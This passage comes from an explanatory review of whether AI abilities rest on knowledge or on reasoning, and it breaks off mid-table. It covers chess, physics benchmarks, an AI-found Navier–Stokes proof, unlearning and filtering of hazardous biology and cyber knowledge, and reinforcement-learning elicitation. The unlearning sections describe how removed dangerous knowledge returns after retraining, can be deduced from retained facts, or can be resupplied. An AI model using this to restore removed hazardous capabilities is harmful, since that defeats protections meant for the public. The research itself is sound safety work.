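The random positions may also have been harder for reasons other than unfamiliarity. Pieces on random squares are often exposed to capture, so a careless move does more damage. The models received each position as a line of text and had to work out where each piece was. In a common opening they could recognize the whole line, but on a random board, misreading one piece could lead to an illegal move even if the model knew the rules. Pleiss and colleagues didn't try other ways of presenting the board. They also gave extra thinking time only to GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so their results don't show how well newer models play when they think for longer.

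### Unfamiliar programming languages

A weaker form of the same problem occurs when a model knows how to do a task but has to do it in an unfamiliar form. Han, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, asked models from 2024 to write simple programs in Brainf\*\*k and Befunge, two deliberately strange programming languages. The tasks included printing a two-letter word, sorting five items and calculating Fibonacci numbers, all of which are easy in ordinary languages. The prompts included the full rules of the language and up to ten worked examples.

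The models averaged 12% in Brainf\*\*k and 29% in Befunge. With ten examples, most printed words correctly in Befunge more than 90% of the time, but almost none ever produced a correct Fibonacci program. OpenAI's o1, which was trained with extensive reinforcement learning for reasoning, was by far the best model in Brainf\*\*k, but it printed words correctly only 65.5% of the time and sorted five items correctly only 1% of the time.

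Han and colleagues argue that pretraining ties a model's reasoning to the forms in which it saw problems. A model that learns to predict text can often succeed by picking up surface patterns, such as that an equals sign tends to follow "5 + 3", without learning to add. They propose teaching reasoning first, by reinforcement learning on simple artificial tasks, and keeping facts in a separate memory. They also want the model to look at only a little text at a time, so that it has fewer accidental patterns to exploit. This resembles the cognitive core, but it would change how models learn to reason as well as where they keep their facts.

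Part of the researchers' evidence comes from Go on a 9 × 9 board. A program that learned entirely by playing beat one that first imitated top human players and then practiced. It won 66% or 92% of the games, depending on how strictly training kept the second program to its original style. With no such restriction and unlimited practice, the researchers expect both programs to end up equally good. The second program's losses therefore reflect staying close to human play more than starting with human knowledge.

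Language is also much harder to learn by trial and error. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible sequences of ten tokens, and hardly any mean anything. Han and colleagues accept that learning from scratch in ordinary language is infeasible, so they want to start with small artificial vocabularies. Nobody can yet tell from the Go experiment whether reasoning learned that way would carry over to law or medicine.

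The test also doesn't cleanly separate knowledge from reasoning. The prompt gave the models the rules of each language, but not the tricks that experienced programmers use to sort numbers in it. Some of the failures may therefore come from not knowing these tricks.

### Scoring knowledge and reasoning in the same answer

*Knowledge or Reasoning?* (2025) scores each step of a model's written answer in two ways. One score measures whether the facts in the step are correct. The other, *information gain*, measures how much the step raises the probability that the model assigns to the right final answer. A step that raises this probability from 30% to 70% is useful, while one that hardly changes it is probably padding.

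In four of five medical tests, models' accuracy depended more closely on their knowledge score than on their reasoning score. Training on worked examples raised the knowledge score by 6.2% on average in medicine but reduced information gain by 38.9%, partly because the models became wordier. A model that had learned to reason from the output of a DeepSeek model did consistently worse in medicine, which the researchers attribute to gaps in its medical knowledge. Its skill at mathematical reasoning evidently didn't make up for those gaps.

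Reinforcement learning raised the medical knowledge score by 12.4 points. The training may have made the models better at recalling the right facts from what they already knew, rather than teaching them new ones.

Information gain is a questionable measure of reasoning, though. Suppose a patient has a dangerous heart rhythm, and the model writes that one of her drugs is known to cause it. That step could greatly raise the probability of the right diagnosis, even though the model only recalled a fact. The two scores measure whether a step is true and whether it is useful, so a recalled fact can score well on both.

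### Fifty unpublished physics calculations

The results of late 2026 look hard to reconcile with the failures in chess and strange programming languages. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan et al., 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from theoretical physicists. A leading expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3. Several of its answers looked wrong until the experts found errors in their own solutions.

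The physicists describe these as "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher uses known techniques to extend a known result. Many contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it so that nobody could guess the new answer from the old one. One problem moves a calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four. A human would find the original paper, adapt its equations and solve them on a computer.

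Without web search, GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 problems, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized large parts of the physics literature. The evidence is strongest for a problem whose notation makes sense only to someone who has read a particular paper. In other cases a model may have rederived a formula from more basic physics, and the test can't distinguish this from recall.

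Some of the mistakes show that having the right source isn't enough. On the black hole problem, two weaker models with web search used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged. Claude Opus 5.5 once took its starting values from a related paper, although the question specified different ones. It didn't make that mistake without web access.

Producing more tokens also didn't make up for being a weaker model. With web search, GPT-6 Astra produced about 18,400 tokens per problem, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash produced 25 times as many and solved 27 problems. The two models probably differ in both knowledge and reasoning, so this result doesn't show which of those DeepSeek's model lacked.

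The physics problems resemble the chess study's nearby positions more than its random ones, because they required new answers but used existing methods. Thinking also reduced GPT-5's loss by the largest percentage on the nearby positions. The two results are therefore less contradictory than they first appear, although the models in the physics test are also much newer.

At the time of the test, agents working alone had not produced a notable breakthrough in theoretical physics. Chandra and colleagues suggest that this is because a clear calculation appears only late in research, after someone has picked a good question and found a solvable version of it. In their experience, agents chose uninteresting questions and were bad at switching to an easier problem when the first one was too hard.

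### What the Navier–Stokes proof owed to known methods

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a proof that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. About 100 agents had first spent 50 hours on the simpler Euler equations, which ignore friction. After they succeeded, OpenAI moved more agents to Navier–Stokes. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the effort began.

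One can make any flow obey the equations by defining the force as whatever produces it. The hard part is finding a flow whose speed becomes infinite while the force stays smooth. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* credits the basic strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid, who combined infinitely many layers, each a well-behaved flow, into one flow that reaches infinite speed. The mathematician Terence Tao explains in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium* (2026) that each new layer is a small, rapidly varying correction that makes the flow more extreme but hardly changes the force.

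By 2023, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used their strategy to make the fluid in a version of the Euler equations reach infinite speed, but only with a rough force. The remaining obstacle was making the force smooth, which Quanta Magazine reports two AI-assisted groups appear to have done. One group was from OpenAI, and the other was Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, who worked on related equations. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the prize problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

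OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* builds its flow around a vortex that becomes narrower and spins faster. On its own, this flow would need an infinite outside force at the edge of the vortex. The proof adds ever finer pulses there, which move momentum within the fluid so that the outside force can stay smooth. The paper's section on earlier work cites methods for tracking waves in a moving fluid and for using oscillations to produce a desired stress, but doesn't mention Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

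Who deserves credit is disputed. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* reports that Buckmaster had put drafts of his work with Alpöge into OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. He says almost nobody else was using their approach, and that he got no answer when he asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on the drafts. OpenAI says rumors of a solved prize problem prompted its effort, but that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. When it published the proof, the company said it couldn't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but called this unlikely. It also said the two sides' proofs differ significantly. Sam Altman said the two approaches appear different, which Buckmaster disputes.

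The dispute also affects how much of the result to credit to reasoning. If the model had learned from the drafts, part of what looks like a discovery would be stored knowledge. Even if it hadn't, the agents could read a saved copy of the internet, which may have included the published papers from Madrid.

The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, roughly seven million times as many as GPT-6 Astra wrote for an average physics problem. Live Science reports that the same effort would have cost a customer $15 million. OpenAI's researchers guided some of the search. They assigned different versions of the problem to different groups of agents, encouraged a range of approaches, and used Codex to collect the best ideas and pass them on. In The New York Times' *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes Millennium Problem in 88 hours*, OpenAI's Dan Roberts compares this role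 to that of a bumblebee carrying pollen between groups.

The known strategy was not enough, since the two people who understood it best had not completed the proof. But this doesn't show that the agents succeeded because they reasoned better. The model may have known useful methods from more parts of mathematics than any one person, and combining them may have mattered as much as the amount of searching. Running the same agents without the internet, on a model that had never seen the papers from Madrid, would show how much the agents depended on the known strategy.

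Two more results followed in November. Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI to prove that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations can reach infinite speed even without an outside force. Tao writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof follows one of the paths mathematicians had expected to work. It first builds an approximate solution numerically and then proves that an exact one lies nearby. Alpöge also used an internal AI model to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a claim about patterns in the prime numbers. Tao writes that this proof appears, from a very early analysis, to rely heavily on modern theories in number theory and geometry. Both results therefore seem to combine a great deal of existing knowledge with reasoning that nobody had managed before.

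Mathematicians may revise these accounts as they learn more, because the proofs are very hard to read. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis exists only as an enormous computer-checkable file. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper is 166 pages long. Two weeks after its release, James Maynard of Oxford told NPR that it had been very difficult to get any human understanding from it (*AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, 2026).

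## What removing knowledge from a model does to its abilities

Removing knowledge from a model is one way to test how much its abilities depend on that knowledge. Developers also have a safety reason to do this. A model that knows a lot about viruses can help a vaccine researcher, but it might also help someone cause an outbreak, and training it to refuse dangerous requests doesn't reliably stop a determined user.

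Removing specific knowledge from a model is meant to disable a dangerous ability while leaving the rest of the model intact. This works only if the ability depends on that knowledge. It fails if the model can derive what is missing, or if someone can supply the knowledge again and the model can use it at once. For example, if an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time with the relevant knowledge and 20% of the time without it, removal works well. If better reasoning raised the second figure to 80%, removal would achieve very little.

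### Unlearning after training

*Unlearning* changes a trained model to remove chosen knowledge or abilities. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) measures how well this works for dangerous subjects, using multiple-choice questions written by experts. Its final version has 3,668 questions. About 1,270 are on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, according to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026). The questions cover knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge or comes before it, because publishing truly dangerous questions would itself be a risk.

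Li and colleagues take a low score to mean that a model probably lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but they don't assume that a high-scoring model is dangerous, because it may be unable to reason through the sequence of steps. They therefore treat knowledge as necessary but not sufficient. Removing knowledge can prevent a model from helping as long as that knowledge is necessary. But a low score would be weaker evidence that a model can't help if the model could derive the missing facts.

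Their unlearning method, RMU, works on the activity inside the network:

1. Keep an unchanged copy of the model for comparison.
2. Give the model texts on the subject it should forget. The *forget loss* measures how far the activity in one chosen layer is from a fixed random pattern of large numbers.
3. Give the model ordinary text, in this case Wikipedia articles. The *retain loss* measures how far the activity in the same layer has moved from the activity in the unchanged copy.
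4. Adjust the weights in that layer and the two before it to reduce the total, and repeat.

total loss = forget loss + α × retain loss

α sets how strongly the training protects everything outside the forbidden subject. Once the activity on that subject looks like the random pattern, later layers can't use it. The table shows accuracy before and after unlearning, and guessing would give 25%. MMLU is the general exam in 57 subjects.

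| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
| Yi 34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

Three older methods did much worse on Zephyr. The one that lowered the biology score most still left it at 43.8%, and the model's MMLU score fell to 51.2%.

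The MMLU column makes RMU look more precise than it is. If accuracy fell by 30 points in two of the 57 subjects, the average would fall by only about one point. Something like this seems to have happened, because the models also lost knowledge of introductory virology and basic computer security, which Li and colleagues had wanted to keep. They didn't try to remove chemistry knowledge because they weren't sure the benefit would justify the damage to general ability.

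### Hidden or erased

A model that can't answer a question may no longer store the answer, or may store it but be unable to use it. Li and colleagues tested for the second possibility by training simple probes on the internal activity of the unlearned models. The probes did only slightly better than chance, which is some evidence that the knowledge was erased, though simple probes can miss stored knowledge. RMU also changes only three layers, so facts stored in the other layers probably remain there but no longer affect the output.

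*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) and other papers report that many abilities that unlearning seems to remove return after light retraining. We would expect this if unlearning methods mostly hide knowledge.

Whether knowledge is hidden or erased also affects what longer thinking can do. Calderon and colleagues considered three ways it might help a model answer a factual question. The model might hit on the right answer just by exploring more possibilities, recall a fact it has stored, or infer the answer from other facts. For example, a model that knows Oasis formed in Manchester, and that the Boardwalk club there put on new bands in the 1990s, could guess that Oasis played there early on. Recall can help only if the model has stored the answer, but inference should help either way. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps recall.

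If that also holds for unlearned facts, longer thinking would be much more likely to recover knowledge that is only hidden than knowledge that is gone. But the facts in that study came from Wikipedia, and many such facts are arbitrary. A model can work out a physics formula from other things it knows far more often than it can work out a band's concert dates.

### Leaving the knowledge out of training

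*Data filtering* leaves chosen material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. This avoids the problem of hidden knowledge for whatever the filter catches, but developers must decide what to exclude before training.

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about the biology in WMDP. Their filter has two stages:

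1. A program looks for words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these words stay in. About 92% of documents pass at this stage, which costs almost nothing.
2. A small trained classifier reads the rest and decides which ones really concern the unwanted subject.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document that matched the word list, about 8.4% of the main training data. A looser version used the classifier for the last part of training, where it removed 5% of documents instead of 9.4%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

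Measuring the result was hard because someone who always picks the longest answer gets 46% on the WMDP biology questions, and the unfiltered model got only about 50%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer without seeing it, which left 868. They also wrote a version in which the model never sees the options together, so it can't compare them. The filtered models scored no better than chance on that version. Their general abilities showed no visible loss.

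The filtered models also withstood up to 300 million tokens of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards. Adding false information to the training data didn't help and often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it familiarized them with the subject.

Filtering whole documents out of training data is imprecise. If a footballer's biography contains one paragraph about knee surgery, the filter has to keep or discard the entire biography. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology. They either let the model read the medical tokens without training it to predict them, or replaced those tokens with a blank marker.

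Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. The largest model trained with medical tokens blanked out predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they removed whole documents instead, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. If developers divide computation evenly between more weights and more text, 7,000 times less computation means about 84 times fewer weights, so the 1.8-billion-weight model with blanked-out tokens performed in medicine roughly like a model with 21 million. The larger model scored about as well as guessing on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects.

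In these experiments, models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did. This suggests that a model may not need to understand a dangerous request to refuse it.

Token filtering also worked better on larger models. If larger models were better at working out medicine from biology, we would expect filtering to work worse on them, so this is evidence for the bet. But all these models were tiny by current standards, and none was trained to reason at length. The factor of 7,000 also measures how well a model predicts text, which is only loosely related to what it can work out.

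*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that removing information from a model doesn't by itself guarantee that the model will relearn it slowly. *DETER* (2026) adds active suppression to filtering, but still finds that models can relearn medicine from little text compared with their original training. We should expect this if filtering leaves general abilities intact, because a model that reads and generalizes well needs few examples to learn a new subject.

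Filters also miss some of what they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford point out that early language models picked up some French from scattered phrases in English documents. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need increasingly thorough filtering.

### Deriving a deleted fact

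Even perfect removal of a fact may not be enough, because other facts can imply it. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the example of an invented family. Suppose a developer deletes the fact that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. If the model still knows that Camila's husband is Xavier Ross and that Wyatt's father is Xavier Ross, anyone can put the two together. (In a real family Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage, so the conclusion would be only a good guess.)

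A model has *deeply* unlearned a fact when nobody can deduce it from what the model still knows. To deeply unlearn the fact about Wyatt, the developer must also delete either the fact about Camila's husband or the one about Wyatt's father. That deleted fact may itself follow from others, such as that Wyatt's sister has the same father, in which case the developer must delete some of those too.

Wu and colleagues taught four models 400 family relationships and 300 biographical facts about 100 invented people, and wrote 48 rules for deducing one relationship from others. They then used four unlearning methods to remove one fact at a time. Removing a fact fully can require deleting other facts that imply it, and more than one set of deletions may be enough. *Recall* is the share of deletions a method made from the set it came closest to completing. *Accuracy* is the share of facts outside that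 set that the model kept.

Removing only the target fact was easy. Removing it deeply, so that it couldn't be deduced from other facts, could require more than ten deletions. No method averaged 80% on both recall and accuracy, and the highest accuracy with a recall of at least 80% was 77%. At that accuracy, the method destroyed about 160 of the nearly 700 other facts to remove one. Even this didn't fully succeed, since someone can still deduce the target whenever recall is below 100%.

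The experiment used 48 rules to make the deductions, so it shows what a perfect reasoner could deduce but not how often the models would have made the same deductions. The models were also small and dated from 2024 or earlier, and knowledge could be removed more cleanly from the larger ones.

The same thing happens with real facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025) describes a model that had unlearned which county Bridgewater Township, New Jersey, is in. The model retained the fact that neighboring Bernardsville is in Somerset County, which makes Somerset a good guess for Bridgewater too.

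*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) sorts the routes to a deleted fact into six kinds. If "the apple is red" is deleted, someone might still recover it from a chain of facts, from a general rule about that variety of apple, by ruling out green and yellow, or by using another name for the same thing. Blocking every route is hard because, as *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) explains, the developer has to work backward from the target fact and choose which supporting knowledge to remove. For reasoning models, *REDaCT* (2026) also requires that the forgotten material not reappear in the chain of thought.

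General knowledge seems to be the hardest kind to remove. *GONE* (2026) reports that commonsense relations were much harder to unlearn than specific facts from an encyclopedia. A model would also use general knowledge to derive a deleted fact, so the premises it needs may often survive unlearning.

### When a task needs several deleted facts

Recovering some deleted facts may not be enough for a task that needs many of them. Suppose a task needs five, and a model recovers each one independently with the same probability. The model recovers all five 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time if that probability is 80%, and 77% of the time if it is 95%. A moderate improvement in reasoning therefore more than doubles the chance of success, and a developer who tested the model only at the lower recovery rate would underestimate how quickly the protection from deleting those facts could disappear.

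Feedback matters as much as reasoning. Suppose a task requires five facts and the model recovers each one 80% of the time. If it learns which facts it got wrong and can retry those once, with the same chance of success, it gets each fact right 96% of the time and all five right 82% of the time. If it learns only that the whole task failed and has to start over, it has a 55% chance of succeeding within two attempts.

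The assumption of independence is also doubtful. If the five facts all follow from one principle, a model may recover all of them or none, depending on whether it knows the principle. At 80% per fact, the chance of recovering all five could then be as high as 80%.

### Models that never saw a whole subject

So far the missing knowledge has been a single fact or part of a subject. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained a model with 13 billion weights only on text from before 1931, so it should know nothing about digital computers. They showed it a few short Python programs and asked it to write new ones, giving it 100 attempts at each problem.

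The model solved a few problems, but every correct program was a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places forward in the alphabet, and it wrote the program that decodes it. This took only changing a plus sign to a minus sign, but it required recognizing that decoding reverses encoding. Larger models of this kind did slightly better, but far worse than models trained on the modern web.

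Levine and colleagues also trained a model on modern text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. The model trained on old text did about as well as the modern one on basic language and numbers, but worse on knowledge, partly because of poor scans of old books. In a controlled test, text from ordinary scanning software gave a model only 30% of the benefit of text that people had transcribed. The older model's failures at programming therefore make the missing subject seem more important than it is. Some later knowledge also got through the filter, including the founding of the United Nations.

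A similar experiment tested whether a model could make scientific discoveries. The Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (2026) reports that the independent researcher Michael Hla trained a model on text from before 1900, then described to the model observations that later led to quantum theory and relativity. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of the photon, but it mostly imitated the language of old physics books without making progress.

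These results suggest that a missing subject is hard to reconstruct. But both models reason poorly compared with the systems that solved the physics problems and the Navier–Stokes problem, and nobody knows how well a strong reasoner with the same gap in its knowledge would do.

Some unwanted abilities need no special knowledge. *No Safe Dose* (2026) studied image generators trained only on pictures that an automatic labeler had not marked as unsafe. One generator still produced unsafe images 16.6% of the time. The labeler might have missed some unsafe pictures, but the problem persisted even when the researchers removed every picture that any of their judges found suspicious. A plausible explanation is that the generators combine harmless elements in harmful ways, which filtering can't prevent without removing the harmless elements too.

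### Supplying the missing knowledge

A user who can give the model the relevant documents may not need it to derive anything. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Models trained on filtered data did poorly from memory but well when they could read the abstract, which shows that filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use them.

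The questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, so the test mostly measures reading comprehension. It doesn't show that the models could have carried out a long project with the supplied material.

A second safeguard, *circuit breaking*, can partly close this gap. Like RMU, it scrambles the model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, so the model has trouble using a passage on those subjects even when the passage is in its prompt. Filtering and circuit breaking together worked better than either alone, but no combination that O'Brien and colleagues tried withstood every attack.

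They add that when dangerous documents are easy to find, a person can read them without a model, so the model may contribute little. A model may contribute more if it can read thousands of papers, notice which ones contradict each other, and explain the result to a beginner. But a filtered model may not know what to search for, like the model that had never learned about corrosion. It may also be worse at telling a sound paper from a bad one.

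How much it matters that removed knowledge can be supplied again depends on who controls the model. A company that runs a filtered model on its own computers can decide what the model may look up. The model's ability to use supplied knowledge is then an advantage, because the company could give approved virologists access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else. But once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can connect the model to any source, and nobody can recall the copies.

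### Hands-on detail and the value of delay

Supporters of removal can reply that the knowledge that matters most in practice is the hardest to derive. A baker knows how dough should feel after ten minutes and what to change if it feels wrong. Chemistry explains why kneading makes dough elastic, but not how long a particular flour will take in a particular kitchen. Laboratory work involves many such details, and many of them depend on particular materials and equipment and can't be derived from general theory.

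Removing knowledge is more effective when a project depends on many details that the model must then guess. If there are 20 and the model guesses each one correctly 95% of the time, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. At 80% each, the chance is about 1%. The model could improve its guesses if someone tried them out and reported back, but experiments take time and materials, and failures may attract attention.

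Much hands-on skill, such as sorting newly hatched chicks by sex, was never written down, so a model trained on unfiltered data lacks it too. Filtering makes a difference only for practical details that someone wrote down, such as why a procedure failed and how they fixed it. The share of useful detail that was written down probably varies a lot between fields. WMDP can't settle the question because it tests factual knowledge with multiple-choice questions, not practical skill.

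Removal may be worthwhile even if models eventually recover what they lost. Openly published models have tended to trail the best closed ones by six to twelve months, according to O'Brien and colleagues. If filtering adds another year before an open model can help with an attack, the delay is useful mainly if governments and companies use it to prepare defenses. For example, Li and colleagues suggest screening all orders for synthetic DNA.

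### An experiment that could separate the two views

*Unlearning as Ablation* (Robert Yang, 2025) proposes a way to test whether models can discover things. The experimenter removes a known result from a model, along with its rewordings, the intermediate results that lead to it, and the chains of reasoning by which the model could reconstruct it. The experimenter then gives the model only basic principles and tools, and asks it to derive the result in a form that a computer can check. One of the paper's examples is a fast method for finding a word in a long text. After the removal, the model would have to reinvent an efficient method, and hidden tests would check whether its program is correct and fast.

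Yang didn't run the experiment, and its outcome would be hard to interpret. If the model succeeds, unlearning may have only hidden the knowledge, and if it fails, unlearning may have damaged its reasoning. The experimenter also has to decide how much to remove, because theorems in mathematics already follow from more basic principles. Removing only the last step makes the problem too easy, while removing almost everything would make it too hard even for most human mathematicians. Removing a little more each time and recording how much of the missing knowledge the model can still work out would be more informative.

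Filtering offers a cleaner version. A developer could train two models that differ only in whether their data included some harmless subject, give both the same training in reasoning, and test them on problems in that subject with increasing amounts of thinking. If P is performance and t is the amount of thinking, the quantity to watch is:

gap(t) = P(unfiltered, t) − P(filtered, t)

Suppose that with little thinking the unfiltered model solves 40% of the problems and the filtered model solves 10%. If long thinking raises these scores to 90% and 30%, the gap has doubled from 30 points to 60, and the missing knowledge matters more as reasoning improves. If the scores instead rise to 90% and 80%, the gap has shrunk to 10 points, and removing knowledge protects less as reasoning improves. A third test, in which both models can read a textbook, would show whether filtering had damaged the reasoning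 itself. The problems must also be hard enough to avoid a ceiling effect, which would shrink the gap by itself.

O'Brien and colleagues, and Rathi and Radford, have already built such pairs of models, but did not train them to reason at length. Repeating the experiment with increasingly strong reasoners would show whether the gap widens or narrows, and the answer may well differ between subject areas.

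## How to tell whether training adds an ability or brings out one already there

A low test score can mean that a model never learned the subject or that it isn't using what it knows. Barring lucky guesses and leaked questions, a test score is only a lower bound on ability. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools, extra thinking time or light training. How much elicitation can raise the score depends on what the model lacked.

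Suppose users tell a model a child's weight in pounds and ask how much of a medicine to give, and the model keeps getting the dose wrong. There are at least three possible reasons.

| What is wrong | What an evaluator would see | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The model never learned the dose per kilogram | It fails even when asked only for that dose | A reference book, or training on the subject |
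| It has everything it needs but rarely uses it | A few attempts out of many are right | A better prompt, more thinking time, or light training |
| It knows the dose and can convert pounds to kilograms, but doesn't combine them | It passes a test of each part but almost never solves the whole problem | The first step of the solution, or examples of combining the parts |

An ordinary test, with one attempt at each problem, can't show whether training added an ability or brought out one already there. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes two measurements that might. The first counts how many complete solutions the model produces over many attempts at the whole problem. The second tests each step separately, with everything before it supplied. Another check is to give the model the first few steps of a correct solution and see how often it can finish.

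### Counting what a model can reach in many attempts

The usual measure for repeated attempts is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a *base model*, which has had only pretraining, has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After reinforcement learning, it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 30 times as many problems on average. The base model overtakes it at the 46th attempt and by 100 attempts has solved about 87% of the problems (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), while the trained model is still at 60%.

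The base model's 2% score on a single attempt doesn't show how many problems it can solve in 100 attempts. A model that always solved the same 2% of the problems and never solved the others would also score 2% on a single attempt, and it would still score 2% after 100.

### The case that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this crossover in real models when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

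In one training run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition that its trained version could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but doesn't give them new ways to reason.

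Guessing could have inflated the base models' results. Answers in that competition (AIME) are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random has about a 64% chance of being right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the written solutions to the hardest problems. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 difficult grade-school problems that the base model had answered correctly, and for 5 of the 6 clear cases among the competition problems.

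Their measure can also detect when training adds abilities. In *distillation*, a model trains on solutions written by a stronger model. Distillation raised pass@k at every number of attempts, as we would expect if the stronger model's solutions contained methods the weaker one lacked.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model with 1.5 billion weights. It examined 29 grade-school problems that the model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In short training runs, most of the improvement came from formatting answers properly. Longer training also improved reasoning modestly.

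### How the count can hide new abilities

Pass@k at large k may be biased against reinforcement learning. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, point out that training typically samples only eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the estimated chance of success is 1/8, and pass@256 is already almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise this figure, but it makes the model's answers less varied, which can lower its chances on other problems. (An estimate from eight attempts is rough. A model with a 1% chance per attempt would sometimes succeed once in eight, and its pass@256 is only about 92%.)

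In their experiment, going from 5 passes through the training problems to 20 raised single-attempt accuracy from 37.3% to 37.7% but lowered pass@256 from 75.2% to 70.6%. Training made some problems solvable that the base model had failed 256 times, but it made a larger number unsolvable. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

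Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, attribute the crossover to the order of training. They trained a model with 1 billion weights from scratch and applied reinforcement learning at various points during pretraining, which raised both pass@1 and pass@32. Pass@32 fell only when they trained the model on worked solutions before applying reinforcement learning. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments and still saw the crossover. Bansal and colleagues also stopped at 32 attempts, and the crossover often appears only with more.

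A more basic problem with asking whether a solution was "already there" is that the longer the task, the less it matters whether the base model could in principle have produced the answer. Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time. It completes the whole solution about once in 38,000 attempts. If training raises the reliability of each step to 99%, it succeeds 37% of the time. The training has only made the model more reliable at steps it could already take, but a problem that was practically out of reach now takes a few attempts.

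### Learning to combine known skills

Researchers can't easily tell what a model learned from trillions of tokens of web text, so several groups have built artificial tasks in which they control what it has learned. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, taught a model functions that transform strings of letters. They then used reinforcement learning to teach it to apply one function to the result of another, which it could do even in combinations it hadn't been trained on. The skill extended to longer chains and to a different task whose basic operations the model had already learned. Training the model to predict the next token on the same data had none of these effects. The reinforcement learning had to include combined functions. When it covered only single functions, the model became excellent at each but still couldn't combine them.

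Qu's experiment shows how much a model's starting point matters in reinforcement learning. It uses two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit. Applied in that order, they change 12345 into 23451 and then into 53451. Qu taught three small models one or both operations, sometimes with examples of combining them, and then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. The table shows the success rate per attempt on new combinations before and after the reinforcement learning.

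| Taught beforehand | Qwen3 1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
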